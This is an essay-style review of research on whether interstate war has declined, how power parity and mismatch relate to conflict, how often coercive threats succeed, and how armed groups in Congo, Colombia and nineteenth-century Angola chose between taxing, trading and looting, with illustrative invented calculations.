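Harrison and Wolf (2011), in *The Frequency of Wars*, argued that wars had become steadily more frequent since 1870. For each year, they counted the pairs of states in a dispute that involved at least a display of force. The count grew by about 2 percent a year until 2001. The world wars disturbed this growth, but the count returned to its pre-1914 trend after 1945. The trend was the same without disputes involving the United States, so the United States was not responsible for the increase.

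At 2 percent a year, the number of disputes grew about 13-fold over 131 years. Over the same period, the number of independent states rose from fewer than 50 to more than 180, and the number of possible pairs from about 1,000 to over 17,000. The number of disputes per pair was therefore slightly lower at the end than at the beginning. Harrison and Wolf knew this, but they thought the total mattered more because all these states have to share one planet.

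The rate per pair can also mislead, because adding countries can lower it even if no government becomes more peaceful. If 20 small and remote countries joined a world of 180 and the number of wars stayed the same, there would be 3,790 more pairs and the rate would fall by 19 percent.

In their published reply, Gleditsch and Pickering objected mainly to calling these disputes wars. They counted only interstate conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths and found none from 2004 to 2010. A straight line through the yearly counts sloped down so slightly that the decline could have been chance. A better fit was a curve that rose until the second half of the nineteenth century, fell, reached a smaller peak around the 1960s and then dropped to its lowest level after the Cold War. International crises had also become less common.

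They suspected that the rise in disputes came largely from better news coverage, since a minor border incident is much easier to find in the records of the 1990s than in those of the 1870s. The rules for separating one dispute from another also give small incidents too much weight. Each world war counts as one dispute, while quarrels over the Spratly Islands, which have less than five square kilometers of land, count as twelve.

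Gleditsch and Pickering were right that Harrison and Wolf had not shown an increase in war. But their own case for a decline depends a good deal on the small number of wars in the last years of their data. Earlier, Small and Singer found no trend in wars from 1816 to 1965 once they adjusted for the number of states.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tried to avoid both sets of problems in his book *Only the Dead*. He counted only uses of force in which both sides took part, which removes most fishing disputes. He divided the count by the number of politically relevant pairs, giving more weight to pairs that were close together or included a great power, so that remote new states would have little effect on the rate. He used a statistical test to find the years in which the rate changed by more than chance would explain.

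Braumoeller found no steady decline in the rate of conflict. By his measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 except the world wars. The rate fell around the end of the Cold War, but only to about the level of the late nineteenth century, which was still higher than in the early nineteenth century. He also found no clear trend in how deadly wars were.

Other writers, including Steven Pinker in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, believe war has become less likely since 1945, citing the absence of fighting between the great powers. This is compatible with most of what Braumoeller found. Great-power wars are such a small fraction of all conflicts that they could become much rarer without noticeably changing the rate he measured. There are also too few of them for a statistical test to distinguish a real decline from luck. The evidence for a decline is therefore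 better for great-power war, where nuclear weapons give governments an obvious reason for caution, than for conflict between states in general.

### The counts for 2025

Conflicts between states have since become more common again. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) reported eight in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in any year since its records began in 1946. The program includes conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, so we can't compare its totals directly with Gleditsch and Pickering's count of wars.

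Most armed conflict still takes place within states. Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one government, also a record, and in 57 of them the government fought an armed group rather than another state. Thirteen of the 65 passed 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992. The 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, according to *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) report that uses the Uppsala data.

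Conflicts between states are few but can be extremely destructive. They made up an eighth of the total in 2025, but Russia's war against Ukraine alone caused at least 94,700 deaths, about 62 percent of battle deaths worldwide. Rustad notes that the rise in conflict between states continued in 2026 with a war between the United States and Iran.

Even a current count of conflicts between states depends on definitions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Global trends in armed conflict* counts six in 2025, up from three the year before. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) counts eight, including fighting that involved Yemen. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) codebook defines a government as whoever controls the capital, so attacks on the Houthi movement, which holds Yemen's capital, would probably count as conflict between states.

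If each of the eight conflicts involved one pair of states, then eight of about 17,000 pairs were fighting, or roughly one in 2,100.

### What did the peaceful pairs have to fight over?

Ethnic groups that live side by side are a useful comparison for rival states because neighbors usually have something to quarrel about. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, Fearon and Laitin (1996) argued that peace between such groups is far more common than large-scale violence, although journalists and scholars tend to give the opposite impression. For Africa, they counted each year as an opportunity for neighboring groups to fight. Blattman's *Why We Fight* summarizes the result as about one major case of ethnic violence a year for every two thousand possible ones.

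This rate is very low, but a country with 40 pairs of neighboring groups would have 2,000 opportunities for an outbreak over 50 years, one per pair each year. If the average rate applied to every pair, the country would have a 63 percent chance of at least one major outbreak in that time.

Fearon and Laitin attributed the peace they described to formal and informal institutions, which they argued usually contain a dispute between individuals before it spreads to their groups. That peace may not be a good guide to how rivals behave without such institutions.

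Some of the peaceful pairs of states also had serious quarrels. Britain and France did not fight each other between 1816 and 1940, but Siverson and Ward describe two arms races, a series of colonial disputes and a crisis at Fashoda in Africa that nearly led to war. Around 1860 the British government took the threat of a French invasion seriously enough to build many coastal forts. These years are evidence that powerful rivals can avoid war, but a table of dyad-years counts them the same as years without a serious quarrel.

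Nobody knows what share of the 918,315 dyad-years resembled the Anglo-French case. If the two states had a serious conflict of interest in 2 percent of them, and every military confrontation arose from such a conflict, then about 23 percent of the dyad-years with a serious conflict saw a confrontation. If they had one in 20 percent, the rate drops to 2.3 percent. These rates don't show how many of the other conflicts ended because the weaker side gave way.

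## Are unequal pairs more peaceful, or do the weak give way?

A country that could never defeat its neighbor has little reason to start a war, and neither does the neighbor if it gets what it wants without fighting. A long peace between them could mean that the strong side leaves the weak one alone, or that the weak side has been making concessions for years. Most research has addressed the simpler question of whether war is more common at parity, when two states have roughly equal power, or under preponderance, when one has a large advantage.

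### Two opposite theories

According to balance-of-power theory, parity keeps the peace because no world government protects states from one another, and a state that nobody can resist will sooner or later impose its will on the rest. Power-transition theory holds the reverse. In this view, one dominant state heads a hierarchy and has shaped the international system to suit itself, and the danger of war comes when a dissatisfied state catches up and wants to change that system.

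The online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* explains that the theories lead to opposite advice. A government that believes in the balance of power should try to match its rivals, while a dominant state that believes in power transition should try to stay far ahead of them and make concessions to rising states.

The basic bargaining model supports neither theory, because the width of the bargaining range depends on what the two sides would lose by fighting, not on their chances of winning. Relative power affects the risk of war only if it changes something else, such as how much a war would destroy or how well each side can predict the result.

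### How researchers measure power

Most studies measure a country's power with the Composite Indicator of National Capability, which averages the country's shares of six world totals.

| Share of the world total | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 20% | 3% |
| Urban population | 10% | 5% |
| Military personnel | 15% | 4% |
| Military spending | 5% | 25% |
| Iron and steel production | 4% | 11% |
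| Energy consumption | 6% | 12% |
| Index | 10% | 10% |

By this measure the two countries are at parity, although Y spends nearly 19 times as much per soldier and would probably win most wars between them. The index also leaves out morale, diplomacy, the quality of government, the distance between countries, and how much of its army a country could spare for a particular opponent.

Some researchers use national income instead, or the income left over once the population has enough to survive. Others have trained a statistical model on the six components to predict which side would win a fight. *The Balance of Power and War* reports that the alternatives correlate strongly with the index, so switching between them is unlikely to change most results. All of these measures could still leave out the same factors, since they rely on things that are easy to count.

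### Parity and preponderance in the data

In Bremer's comparison of war-prone pairs from 1816 to 1965, states were less likely to go to war if one of them was overwhelmingly stronger. The lack of such an imbalance ranked fifth in importance among six conditions that made war more likely, behind being neighbors, having no alliance, lacking an advanced economy and lacking democracy.

Unequal pairs may look more peaceful than they are if researchers ignore the size of the countries. In *Gravitating toward War*, Hegre (2008) compared conflict to gravity, which is stronger between bodies that are large and close together. Large, powerful countries are more able to fight and have more reasons to. Hegre found that unequal pairs had fewer conflicts, but that an increase in one country's power still raised the risk of conflict.

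Inequality can make conflict less likely even while a strong state's greater reach makes it more likely. In an invented example, a strong state doubles its power. Its greater reach makes conflict with a weak neighbor 30 percent more likely, while the greater inequality makes it 10 percent less likely, for a net increase of 17 percent. So even if unequal pairs fight less than equal ones of similar size, a country doesn't necessarily become less dangerous to its neighbors by outgrowing them.

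The answer also seems to depend on how researchers set up the data. *The Balance of Power and War* runs the same test on two setups of data about military confrontations from 1816 to 2014. When the data show which country started each confrontation, the stronger one was more likely to have done so. A country with ten times its opponent's power had an estimated 21 percent or so higher odds of starting a confrontation than a country facing an equal. When the data show only whether a confrontation began, unequal pairs had fewer of them. The chapter treats these results as contradictory and doesn't explain why they differ.

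The two findings may be compatible. Suppose 1,000 equal pairs of states have 20 confrontations, with each side starting 10. Another 1,000 unequal pairs have 16, of which the stronger states start 11 and the weaker ones five. The unequal pairs have fewer confrontations because the weaker states start half as many as they would against equals, even though the stronger states start slightly more. In the real data, both effects are too small to explain much about who fights whom.

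Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, doubts that parity causes conflict. New states tend to appear in clusters, for instance when an empire breaks up, and then develop in similar ways. Neighbors of the same age therefore start with similar power, and the gap between them changes little afterwards. If new neighbors also have more to quarrel about, parity will correlate with conflict without causing it.

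In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 pairs of new neighbors are roughly equal in power, and 10 percent of all 1,000 pairs have a dispute. Of 1,000 pairs of old neighbors, 200 are roughly equal, and 2 percent of all 1,000 pairs have a dispute. Within each group, equal and unequal pairs have disputes at the same rate. But combining the groups gives 84 disputes among the 1,000 equal pairs and 36 among the 1,000 unequal pairs.

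Gibler found that the link between parity and militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared when he controlled for any one of several measures of the conditions under which states entered the international system. He found no link between parity and war in that period. He also notes, crediting his colleague Marc Hutchison, that most wars are between unequal states or coalitions.

Gibler's result weakens Bremer's as evidence that inequality itself prevents war. It is less of a problem for power-transition theory, which is about one state catching up with another. If the balance of power within most pairs hardly changes, those pairs provide little evidence about what happens when it does.

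### When strength and shares diverge

Inequality may matter less than whether each side already has about as much as it could get by fighting. Robert Powell made this argument in his 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power*. In the earlier unequal example, A could expect 0.85 of the prize from a war. If A already holds 0.90, neither side can gain by attacking. If A holds only 0.50 with the same military balance, it has a reason to demand more, and it may misjudge how much B will give up.

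Unequal neighbors may be at peace because the strong side took what it could long ago and has nothing left to fight over.

Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, worked out a simple version of the idea. Existing institutions fix how two sides, A and B, share a prize in peacetime, and the sides can't renegotiate. Each side then learns what a war would cost it, which is equally likely to be any amount from zero to the value of the whole prize. A attacks if its chance of winning, minus this cost as a fraction of the prize, is greater than its peacetime share. The probability of war is therefore the gap between A's chance of winning and its share, which Herrera and colleagues call the mismatch.

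| A's chance of winning | A's share in peacetime | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 90% | 50% | 40% |

Equal strength is peaceful in the first row but dangerous in the third, and a large military advantage is peaceful in the second but dangerous in the fourth.

The simple version depends heavily on the shares being fixed. When Herrera and colleagues let the two sides bargain under the threat of force, war disappeared from the model's final period, as in Fearon's model. War could still happen earlier, because an indecisive war would give the winner more power in later bargaining, which creates a commitment problem. Here, a military advantage can be a reason to attack even without a mismatch, since the stronger side expects to win and become even stronger.

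Herrera and colleagues then looked at 325 pairs of neighboring countries between 1960 and 2011. They measured a country's military strength by its share of the pair's soldiers, and its peacetime benefits by its share of the pair's combined national income. If a country had 70 percent of the soldiers and half the income, the mismatch would be 0.2. By their basic estimate, a mismatch of this size raises the odds of a new conflict by about 55 percent compared with no mismatch. The association held under three different sets of controls.

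These are correlations, as Herrera and colleagues acknowledge, and cause and effect could be reversed. A government that expects a fight may recruit more soldiers than its economy would normally support, which creates a mismatch. North Korea's huge army results partly from its conflict with the South. National income is also an odd measure of a country's peacetime benefits, because other researchers use it to measure power. Finally, they measured the start of militarized disputes, not wars.

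### How often threats work

If the weak usually give way, threats by strong states should usually succeed. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases we can use to test this. A compellent threat is meant to make the target make a change, such as handing over land or replacing a minister, while a deterrent threat is meant to stop the target from acting.

Sechser counted a threat only if one state made an explicit demand of another and threatened military force if it refused. The demand had to be for a material change, so China's 1950 warning to the United States not to enter North Korea doesn't count, because American troops had not yet crossed the border. He also left out threats between states already at war, and demands that a country accept the loss of something its opponent had already seized. He included bluffs and ultimatums that the threatening state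 may have wanted the target to reject, because the target could not be sure at the time which threats were sincere.

Targets complied in full with 87 of the 210 threats, or 41 percent. Strong challengers did worse than weak ones.

| Type of threat | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger had the larger military budget | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear challenger, non-nuclear target | 33 | 18.2% |
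| All other threats | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger displayed or mobilized forces | 162 | 50.0% |
| No display of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) similarly finds that strong states succeed about a third of the time. Coercion may also have become less effective. Dziubinski's *Compellence* (2004) found that after the Second World War states tried to compel each other about as often as before, but their success rate dropped quickly and stayed low.

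The weak side can still lose what it had after a threat fails, though. Sechser's success rates don't count partial compliance as success, or cases where the challenger went on to take what it wanted by force. The American threat to Iraq in 1990 counts as a failure because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait, but the United States and its allies then drove the Iraqi army out. Stalin's demands on Finland in 1939 also count as a failure because Finland refused them, but it ended up losing more territory than he had asked for.

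### Why strong states' threats fail

Strong states may fail more often because they ask for more, as Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. Consider a challenger that would win a war 40 percent of the time and lose 0.15 of the prize's value by fighting. The target would lose 0.05 by fighting if it is tough and 0.10 if it is weak, and the challenger can't tell which it is. Any target would accept a demand for 0.45, but only a weak one would accept 0.50. If there is a 30 percent chance that the target is tough, the larger demand yields 0.425 on average, which is less than the certain 0.45, so the challenger makes the smaller demand and always succeeds.

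A stronger challenger would win a war 70 percent of the time, lose only 0.05 by fighting and do twice as much harm to the target. Its safe demand is 0.80, and its risky demand is 0.90, which is worth 0.825 on average. It makes the risky demand, and 30 percent of its threats fail. It is less successful than the weaker challenger by Sechser's measure, but it gets nearly twice as much.

By the same reasoning, threats should succeed more often when the challenger believes its target is probably tough, because it then asks for less. A high success rate can therefore be a sign of modest demands.

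Weak targets also have a reason to refuse if they expect more demands later. A weak target that faced the stronger challenger only once would give up as much as 0.90 of the prize to avoid a war. But giving in would reveal its weakness, and in a later dispute the challenger would demand 0.90 instead of the 0.80 it would ask of a tough opponent. If the target values the later prize half as much as the present one, losing that extra 0.10 later is as bad as losing 0.05 now, so it will fight rather than give up more than 0.85.

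A challenger that understood this could lower its demand or offer something in return. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate how much the target fears for its reputation, and so to offer too little. Stalin was confident that the Finns would not dare fight him. His negotiators tried to find Finland's limits by pointing at a map and asking about one island after another, but the Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

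The Soviet Union made demands of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in the same autumn. All three accepted Soviet bases, and in 1940 the Soviet Union annexed them. Finland lost land but remained independent. The Baltic states were more exposed and might have fared worse if they had fought, but their fate shows why a weak government might doubt that a concession will be the last.

The reputation argument also has some statistical support. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018) examined more than 200 threats and found that targets were more willing to give in when they did not expect future challenges.

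Pauly offers a different explanation, that targets fear punishment even if they comply. A more credible threat doesn't help then, because the target sees no benefit in obeying. He illustrates this with efforts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. On both accounts, a strong state gets less from its power because it can't convince others that it will show restraint.

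### Concessions that leave no record

The weak states that give way most easily may never receive a threat. The table below follows 100 invented cases where a strong state wants something a weak neighbor has.

| What happens | Occasions | Does the weak side lose it? | Recorded as a threat? | Recorded as a war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak side gives it up before any threat | 60 | Yes | No | No |
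| Weak side gives it up after a threat | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak side refuses, then loses a war | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak side refuses, and the strong side backs down | 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Strong side never asks | 25 | No | No | No |

The weak side lost what it had on 71 of the 100 occasions, but 60 of those losses appear in neither the record of wars nor the record of threats. A historian who counted only the five wars might wrongly conclude that the strong usually leave the weak alone. One who studied only the 15 threats, of which six (40 percent) succeeded, might wrongly conclude that the weak usually stand firm.

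Nobody knows how large the first row really is. Sechser left out implicit demands because he wanted cases in which both sides understood what the challenger was asking for. He thinks the omission matters less for compellent threats than for deterrent ones, since it is hard to hint at a demand for a specific action. That is reasonable for a demand such as a particular island, but less convincing for general obedience. During the Cold War, Finland stayed out of Western alliances and took care not to offend Moscow without needing a new ultimatum each time.

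The usual lists of disputes and crises have an even larger gap. Sechser warns that because they record military action or a higher risk of war, they may miss the most successful threats, which make the target comply immediately. Only 124 of the 1,881 militarized disputes from 1918 to 2001 seem to match one of his cases.

This selection could also explain part of the poor record of strong challengers. Once the easy targets have given way, a strong state has only the stubborn ones left to threaten. A weaker challenger may make threats only when it has a special reason to expect success, which would raise its success rate. If so, the gap between 36 and 60 percent is weak evidence of what would happen if a strong and a weak state made the same demand of the same target.

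Threats to protect the existing situation seem to work somewhat more often than threats to change it. Sechser cites studies by Paul Huth and Vesna Danilovic in which threats to defend another state succeeded 59 and 50 percent of the time, respectively. This would give some advantage to whoever already holds what is in dispute, but selection affects these figures too, because a threat can seem to have prevented an attack that nobody had planned.

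### When the weak fight back

The stronger side won roughly 70 percent of wars between very unequal opponents since 1800, but only about half of those after 1950, according to Ivan Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book *How the Weak Win Wars*. Arreguín-Toft attributed many of the weaker side's wins to strategy. Weak sides did better when they avoided the kind of fighting their opponents had prepared for, such as by answering a conventional invasion with guerrilla war.

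Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) analyzes 122 wars and military interventions since the Second World War. Major powers failed to achieve their main political aim in almost 40 percent of their operations against weak opponents. They did better when force alone could achieve their aim, such as removing a government, than when they needed the target to change its behavior. This fits Schelling's point that brute force can accomplish only what needs no collaboration.

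These figures depend on what counts as winning. The Soviet Union won the war of 1939–40 if judged by territory, but the result looks much worse when the gains are weighed against the losses. A great power that withdraws from a distant colony after ten years has lost by most definitions, even if the other side suffered many times more deaths. A ratio based on total resources can also overstate the imbalance, because a great power usually sends only part of its army to a small war.

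The weak states in these wars were also atypical, because their leaders either thought resistance was worth the losses or saw no alternative. Weak states in general could therefore have a much lower chance of success, even though half of those that fought succeeded. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not fight in 1939, so they don't appear among the wars that the strong side won.

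## When does a stronger party buy, tax or seize?

In the bargaining model, A and B divide a prize that already exists. Most wealth has to be produced, though, and people who expect to lose it may produce less, hide it, move away or prepare to fight. A stronger party that wants their wealth can buy it, take a regular share as a tax, or seize everything at once, and its choice affects how much there will be to take next year.

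### Fighting over what both sides produce

Suppose A has 60 workers and B has 40. Each side decides how many of them will produce food and how many will fight. Every producer makes one unit of food, and the two sides fight over all of it. If A has f fighters and B has g, A's share of the food is

fᵐ / (fᵐ + gᵐ)

and B gets the rest. The number m measures how decisive fighting is. When m is 1, each side's share equals its share of the fighters, which is the basic formula in *The theory of contests*, a survey of such models. A side with twice as many fighters as its opponent gets 67 percent of the food if m is 1 and 94 percent if m is 4.

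An extra fighter raises A's share but leaves less food to divide. If m is 1, neither side can gain by changing its number of fighters once both have 25. A's remaining 35 workers and B's 15 produce 50 units, and each side gets 25. If A moved five more workers into fighting, it would get 55 percent of 45 units, or slightly less than 25.

A started with one and a half times as many workers as B, but both end up with the same income. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this kind of result the paradox of power. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), he argued that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to put more of their resources into fighting. Here B uses 63 percent of its workers as fighters and A uses 42 percent. The conflict still leaves B worse off, since it would have had 40 units if the two sides had left each other alone.

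The paradox weakens when the gap in resources is very large, and it disappears when fighting is also decisive enough.

| Workers (A, B) | m | Fighters (A, B) | Income (A, B) | A's income as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40 | 1 | 25, 25 | 25, 25 | 1 |
| 90, 10 | 1 | 21.6, 10 | 46.8, 21.6 | 2.2 |
| 90, 10 | 4 | 19.2, 10 | 65.9, 4.8 | 13.7 |

In the second row, all ten of B's workers fight. B lives entirely on food that A produced and gets more than twice what it could have made by itself. In the third row, all of B's workers fight again, but B gets less than half of what it could have made by itself. A has nine times as many workers as B and ends up with almost 14 times as much income.

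The paradox can also fail when one side has better weapons. Suppose A and B have 50 workers each and m is 1, but one of A's fighters is as effective as 16 of B's. A then uses only 10 workers as fighters, while B uses 40. The other 50 workers produce 50 units, of which A gets 40 and B gets 10. B uses four times as many fighters as A but gets a quarter as much, so extra effort is better protection against a richer opponent than against one with much better weapons.

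Differences in weapons and transport may have affected raiding on the Great Plains of North America before the reservation system. Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, argues that Native American groups tended to negotiate when they expected to gain more from it than from fighting. Horses spread slowly, so the groups that got them first had a temporary advantage in war. Horses also made buffalo hunting more productive, which made hunting territory more valuable. Benson uses the uneven arrival of horses and guns, along with disease and drought, to explain changes in where groups raided and where they traded.

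The contest model leaves out options that real opponents have, such as making a deal, hiding their food or destroying each other. The model also covers only one harvest, so A has no reason to care whether B's workers produce anything next year.

### Looting once or taxing every year

Suppose an armed gang could seize goods worth 60 from a village, but the villagers would then leave and the gang would get nothing more. The gang could instead stay and collect a tax. Without a tax, the village would produce 100 a year. Each percentage point of tax lowers output by one unit, because people have less reason to work. The gang collects the most at 50 percent, when output is 50 and the tax brings in 25. At 80 percent, output is 20 and the tax brings in 16.

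Whether a gang gains more by taxing or looting depends on how long it expects to stay. Suppose it can collect 25 a year in tax or seize 60 at once. If rivals have a 25 percent chance of driving it out after each year's collection, it can expect to collect 25 / 0.25 = 100 in total, so it should tax. If the chance is 50 percent, it can expect to collect only 50, so it should loot.

The economist Mancur Olson used the term "roving bandit" for an armed group that loots and moves on, and "stationary bandit" for one that stays and taxes. A stationary bandit benefits from keeping other raiders away. If it taxes harvests at 50 percent, it gets half of any harvest it saves from them. It may also settle disputes or protect markets, since both can increase the output it taxes.

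The villagers keep 25 a year under this tax, compared with 100 if nobody took anything. The tax is therefore still predation, even though the gang has a reason to keep them alive and working. They are better off than before only if other raiders had been leaving them with less than 25.

### Armed groups and mines in eastern Congo

Researchers can't easily study how early rulers came to tax people, because states produced the first statistics. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) looked for the same behavior among armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government had lost control of large areas. Surveyors visited 239 villages with 411 mining sites between them. They spent a week in each village, reconstructing its history from 1995 to 2013 by talking with elders and people who knew the mines and by interviewing households privately.

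The study compares gold with coltan, a mineral used in electronics. Coltan is bulky. A miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms. A gold miner typically finds no more than ten grams a day, which is easy to hide or even swallow. The price of coltan rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram in 2000, when processing firms rushed to buy it before the launch of a Sony game console, and collapsed at the end of that year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset. Armed groups in Congo caused neither change, so Sánchez de la Sierra could use both to test how the value of what people produce affects the behavior of those who might take it.

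When coltan became more valuable, armed groups took control of coltan mines, taxed the sacks as they left by road and guarded the miners. They did this mainly at mines near airstrips, where traders could export the mineral. When gold became more valuable, they took control of the villages where miners' families spent their earnings. They sold miners permits to work, taxed the food markets and set up offices to collect the money. Doubling the American price of coltan raised an index of taxation, control and protection at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the price of gold raised a similar index in gold villages by 0.33.

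Some of these groups came to look much like governments. By 2017 one of them had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It had its own anthem, held a census, punished theft and tax evasion, and taxed businesses at 10 percent of turnover.

High prices also brought violence, because the groups had to win control of what they wanted to tax. From 1999 to 2000, the share of areas attacked rose by 65 percentage points among coltan areas and 25 points among gold areas. A lasting system of taxation can therefore begin with a war over who collects the taxes.

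Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a local or regional militia than with no stationary bandit, and 0.32 higher under units of the Congolese army, which ran their own illegal protection rackets. It was no higher under groups that represented foreign ethnic interests.

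These differences could arise because different groups chose different villages. Sánchez de la Sierra therefore also used a 2003 peace agreement that made many groups leave villages they would otherwise have kept. By this method, the benefit from a militia was larger, at 0.71 standard deviations, and the foreign-linked groups still brought no reliable benefit.

Those groups guarded the mines about as often as the others did, in 62 percent of the years they were in control, but they also carried out 60 percent of the recorded attacks on villages. The prospect of tax revenue seems to have been enough to make them protect production, but not enough to make the villagers better off. Militias had closer ties to the villagers they taxed, and the army had a mandate to protect villagers. So whether the villagers gained may have depended partly on whether the group cared about them, as Wei Dai suspected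 is true of peace in general.

The data's main weakness is that they rely on people's memories of events up to 20 years earlier. Also, the villagers' usual alternative to a militia was repeated pillage. A militia that improved their lives might make life worse in a country with working courts.

*On the Ends of the State*, a related study by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, tested whether it matters how long a group expects to keep collecting taxes. When a Congolese military operation made it impossible for rebels to go on taxing villages, the rebels began to plunder the people they had previously taxed. This didn't happen when the government negotiated with them instead, although negotiation damaged the government's own legitimacy. A campaign that ends an armed group's expectation of future revenue without disarming it can therefore make the group's victims worse off.

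### Coffee, oil and the supply of fighters

When what a region produces rises in value, armed groups have more to take, but potential fighters can also get better jobs. Dube and Vargas (2009), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, separated these effects by comparing coffee, which needs many workers, with oil, which needs few. They used a record of more than 21,000 violent events from 1988 to 2005 in Colombia's civil war. When the world price of a product changed, they checked whether violence changed more in the municipalities that produced it than in the rest of the country.

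The final version of the study, published in 2013, covers more than 950 municipalities. The price of coffee fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. Compared with areas that didn't grow coffee, the average coffee municipality had 18 percent more guerrilla attacks, 31 percent more attacks by right-wing paramilitary groups and 14 percent more deaths as a result. Wages and working hours also fell there. The price of oil rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in the average oil municipality rose by 14 percent relative to other areas.

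Armed groups in Colombia could offer poor rural workers an income. The paramilitaries reportedly paid regular wages above the legal minimum, and the largest guerrilla group gave its members food and clothing. Oil attracted the groups as a source of money. They drilled into pipelines and sold the oil on the black market, and they took money that local governments received from oil companies. Dube and Vargas describe one case in which the mayors of six oil municipalities gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their towns' budgets.

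They also tested other explanations. Satellite images showed no sign that coffee farmers had switched to growing coca, the raw material of cocaine, when the price of coffee fell. Paramilitary massacres increased in the oil region, which makes it unlikely that the groups were simply providing security there. Sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil.

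More than 350 quantitative studies have looked at how commodity prices affect conflict, with very mixed results. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, selected 46 that used price changes that originated outside the region, as the Colombian study did. They could put 88 estimates from 37 of these on a common scale. The table below gives the change in conflict, in standard deviations, when the price rises by one standard deviation.

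| Product | Average effect in these studies | Average if the true effect varies between studies |
|---|---|---|
| Farm products | −0.021 | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals that people dig by hand | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| All types together | −0.001 | +0.004 |

The overall effect is close to zero because the effects of different products cancel out. Even small effects for individual products can imply large changes in practice. Blair and colleagues calculate that the effect for farm products would mean 55 percent fewer attacks in the coffee regions of Peru and Colombia after coffee prices rose by 190 percent in the 1990s.

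The evidence is strongest for oil. The estimates for farm products suggest that the true effect varies between studies, in which case the measured effect could be due to chance. Some of that variation makes sense, because not all crops need many workers. In one study, higher banana prices made conflict worse only where large plantations grew the bananas.

Gold and diamonds that people dig by hand provide a lot of work but are also easy to carry off. Higher prices for these minerals seem to cause slightly more conflict, so the attraction of loot may outweigh the effect of better jobs. Higher prices have no clear effect on conflict around commercial mines, though there were only four estimates for them. This might be because it is hard for rebels to run a mine or move tons of ore.

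More recent work supports the finding for farm products. The meta-analysis included a study of the outbreak of full civil wars, which had found little effect of farm prices. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, traced this result to how researchers calculate each country's average export price. The earlier study updated each product's weight in that average as the country's exports changed. Political trouble can change a country's exports before a war begins, so this method can confuse the effects of prices with those of the trouble. Ciccone used the same data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007 but kept the weights fixed. With fixed weights, a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices reduced the risk of a civil war starting by about 30 percent.

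All of these studies measure violence, so a district where an armed group taxes everyone without resistance would look peaceful in their data, just as a weak state that always gives way doesn't appear in lists of threats. High coffee prices seem to have reduced violence by giving potential recruits a better income, rather than by making armed groups need coffee farmers. This evidence is less relevant to a strong party that can fight without recruiting poor workers.

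### How villages traded with armed caravans

Trading caravans in nineteenth-century west central Africa often had the means and a reason to loot. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people and traveled far inland to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber from villages that were mostly unfortified. The villagers could get guns only from the traders. A caravan could also rob a village and escape to the coast, while the villagers had to stay near their land. Yet by the end of the century, nearly $4 million worth of legal exports from inland producers left through Angola each year.

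*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007) explains how this trade was possible. Suppose, using invented figures, that a caravan can earn 10 by staying at home. If a village keeps a large stock of ivory and rubber, the caravan can earn 15 by trading for it or 20 by stealing it, so it steals. If the villagers keep barely enough to live on, stealing is worth only 5 after travel costs, and the caravan stays at home. The villagers are then safe but have nobody to trade with.

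Credit solved this problem. The traders handed over cloth, alcohol or tobacco first, and the villagers collected the ivory or rubber afterwards. The caravan still earned 15 but had to wait for it. If it valued a later payment at 80 percent of an immediate one, the deal was worth 12, more than staying at home or stealing. The villagers had a reason to deliver, because a caravan that came back and found nothing would take what little they had.

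Creditors also had a reason to stop other caravans from raiding the villagers, who had to survive to repay their debts in rubber. The villagers tended to quickly use up what they received, which left little for anyone to take back.

Some wealth, such as cattle, was harder to keep out of reach. Suppose a village's cattle made looting worth 13. The caravan in the example would now attack, because trade on credit is worth only 12 to it. A more patient caravan that valued later payments at 95 percent would still trade, because the deal would be worth 14.25 to it, and it would pay up to 1.25 for permission. Leeson argues that this is why village leaders demanded tribute from traders stronger than themselves. They couldn't prevent a caravan from looting, but they could refuse to produce for it, and tribute from patient traders helped cover losses to impatient ones.

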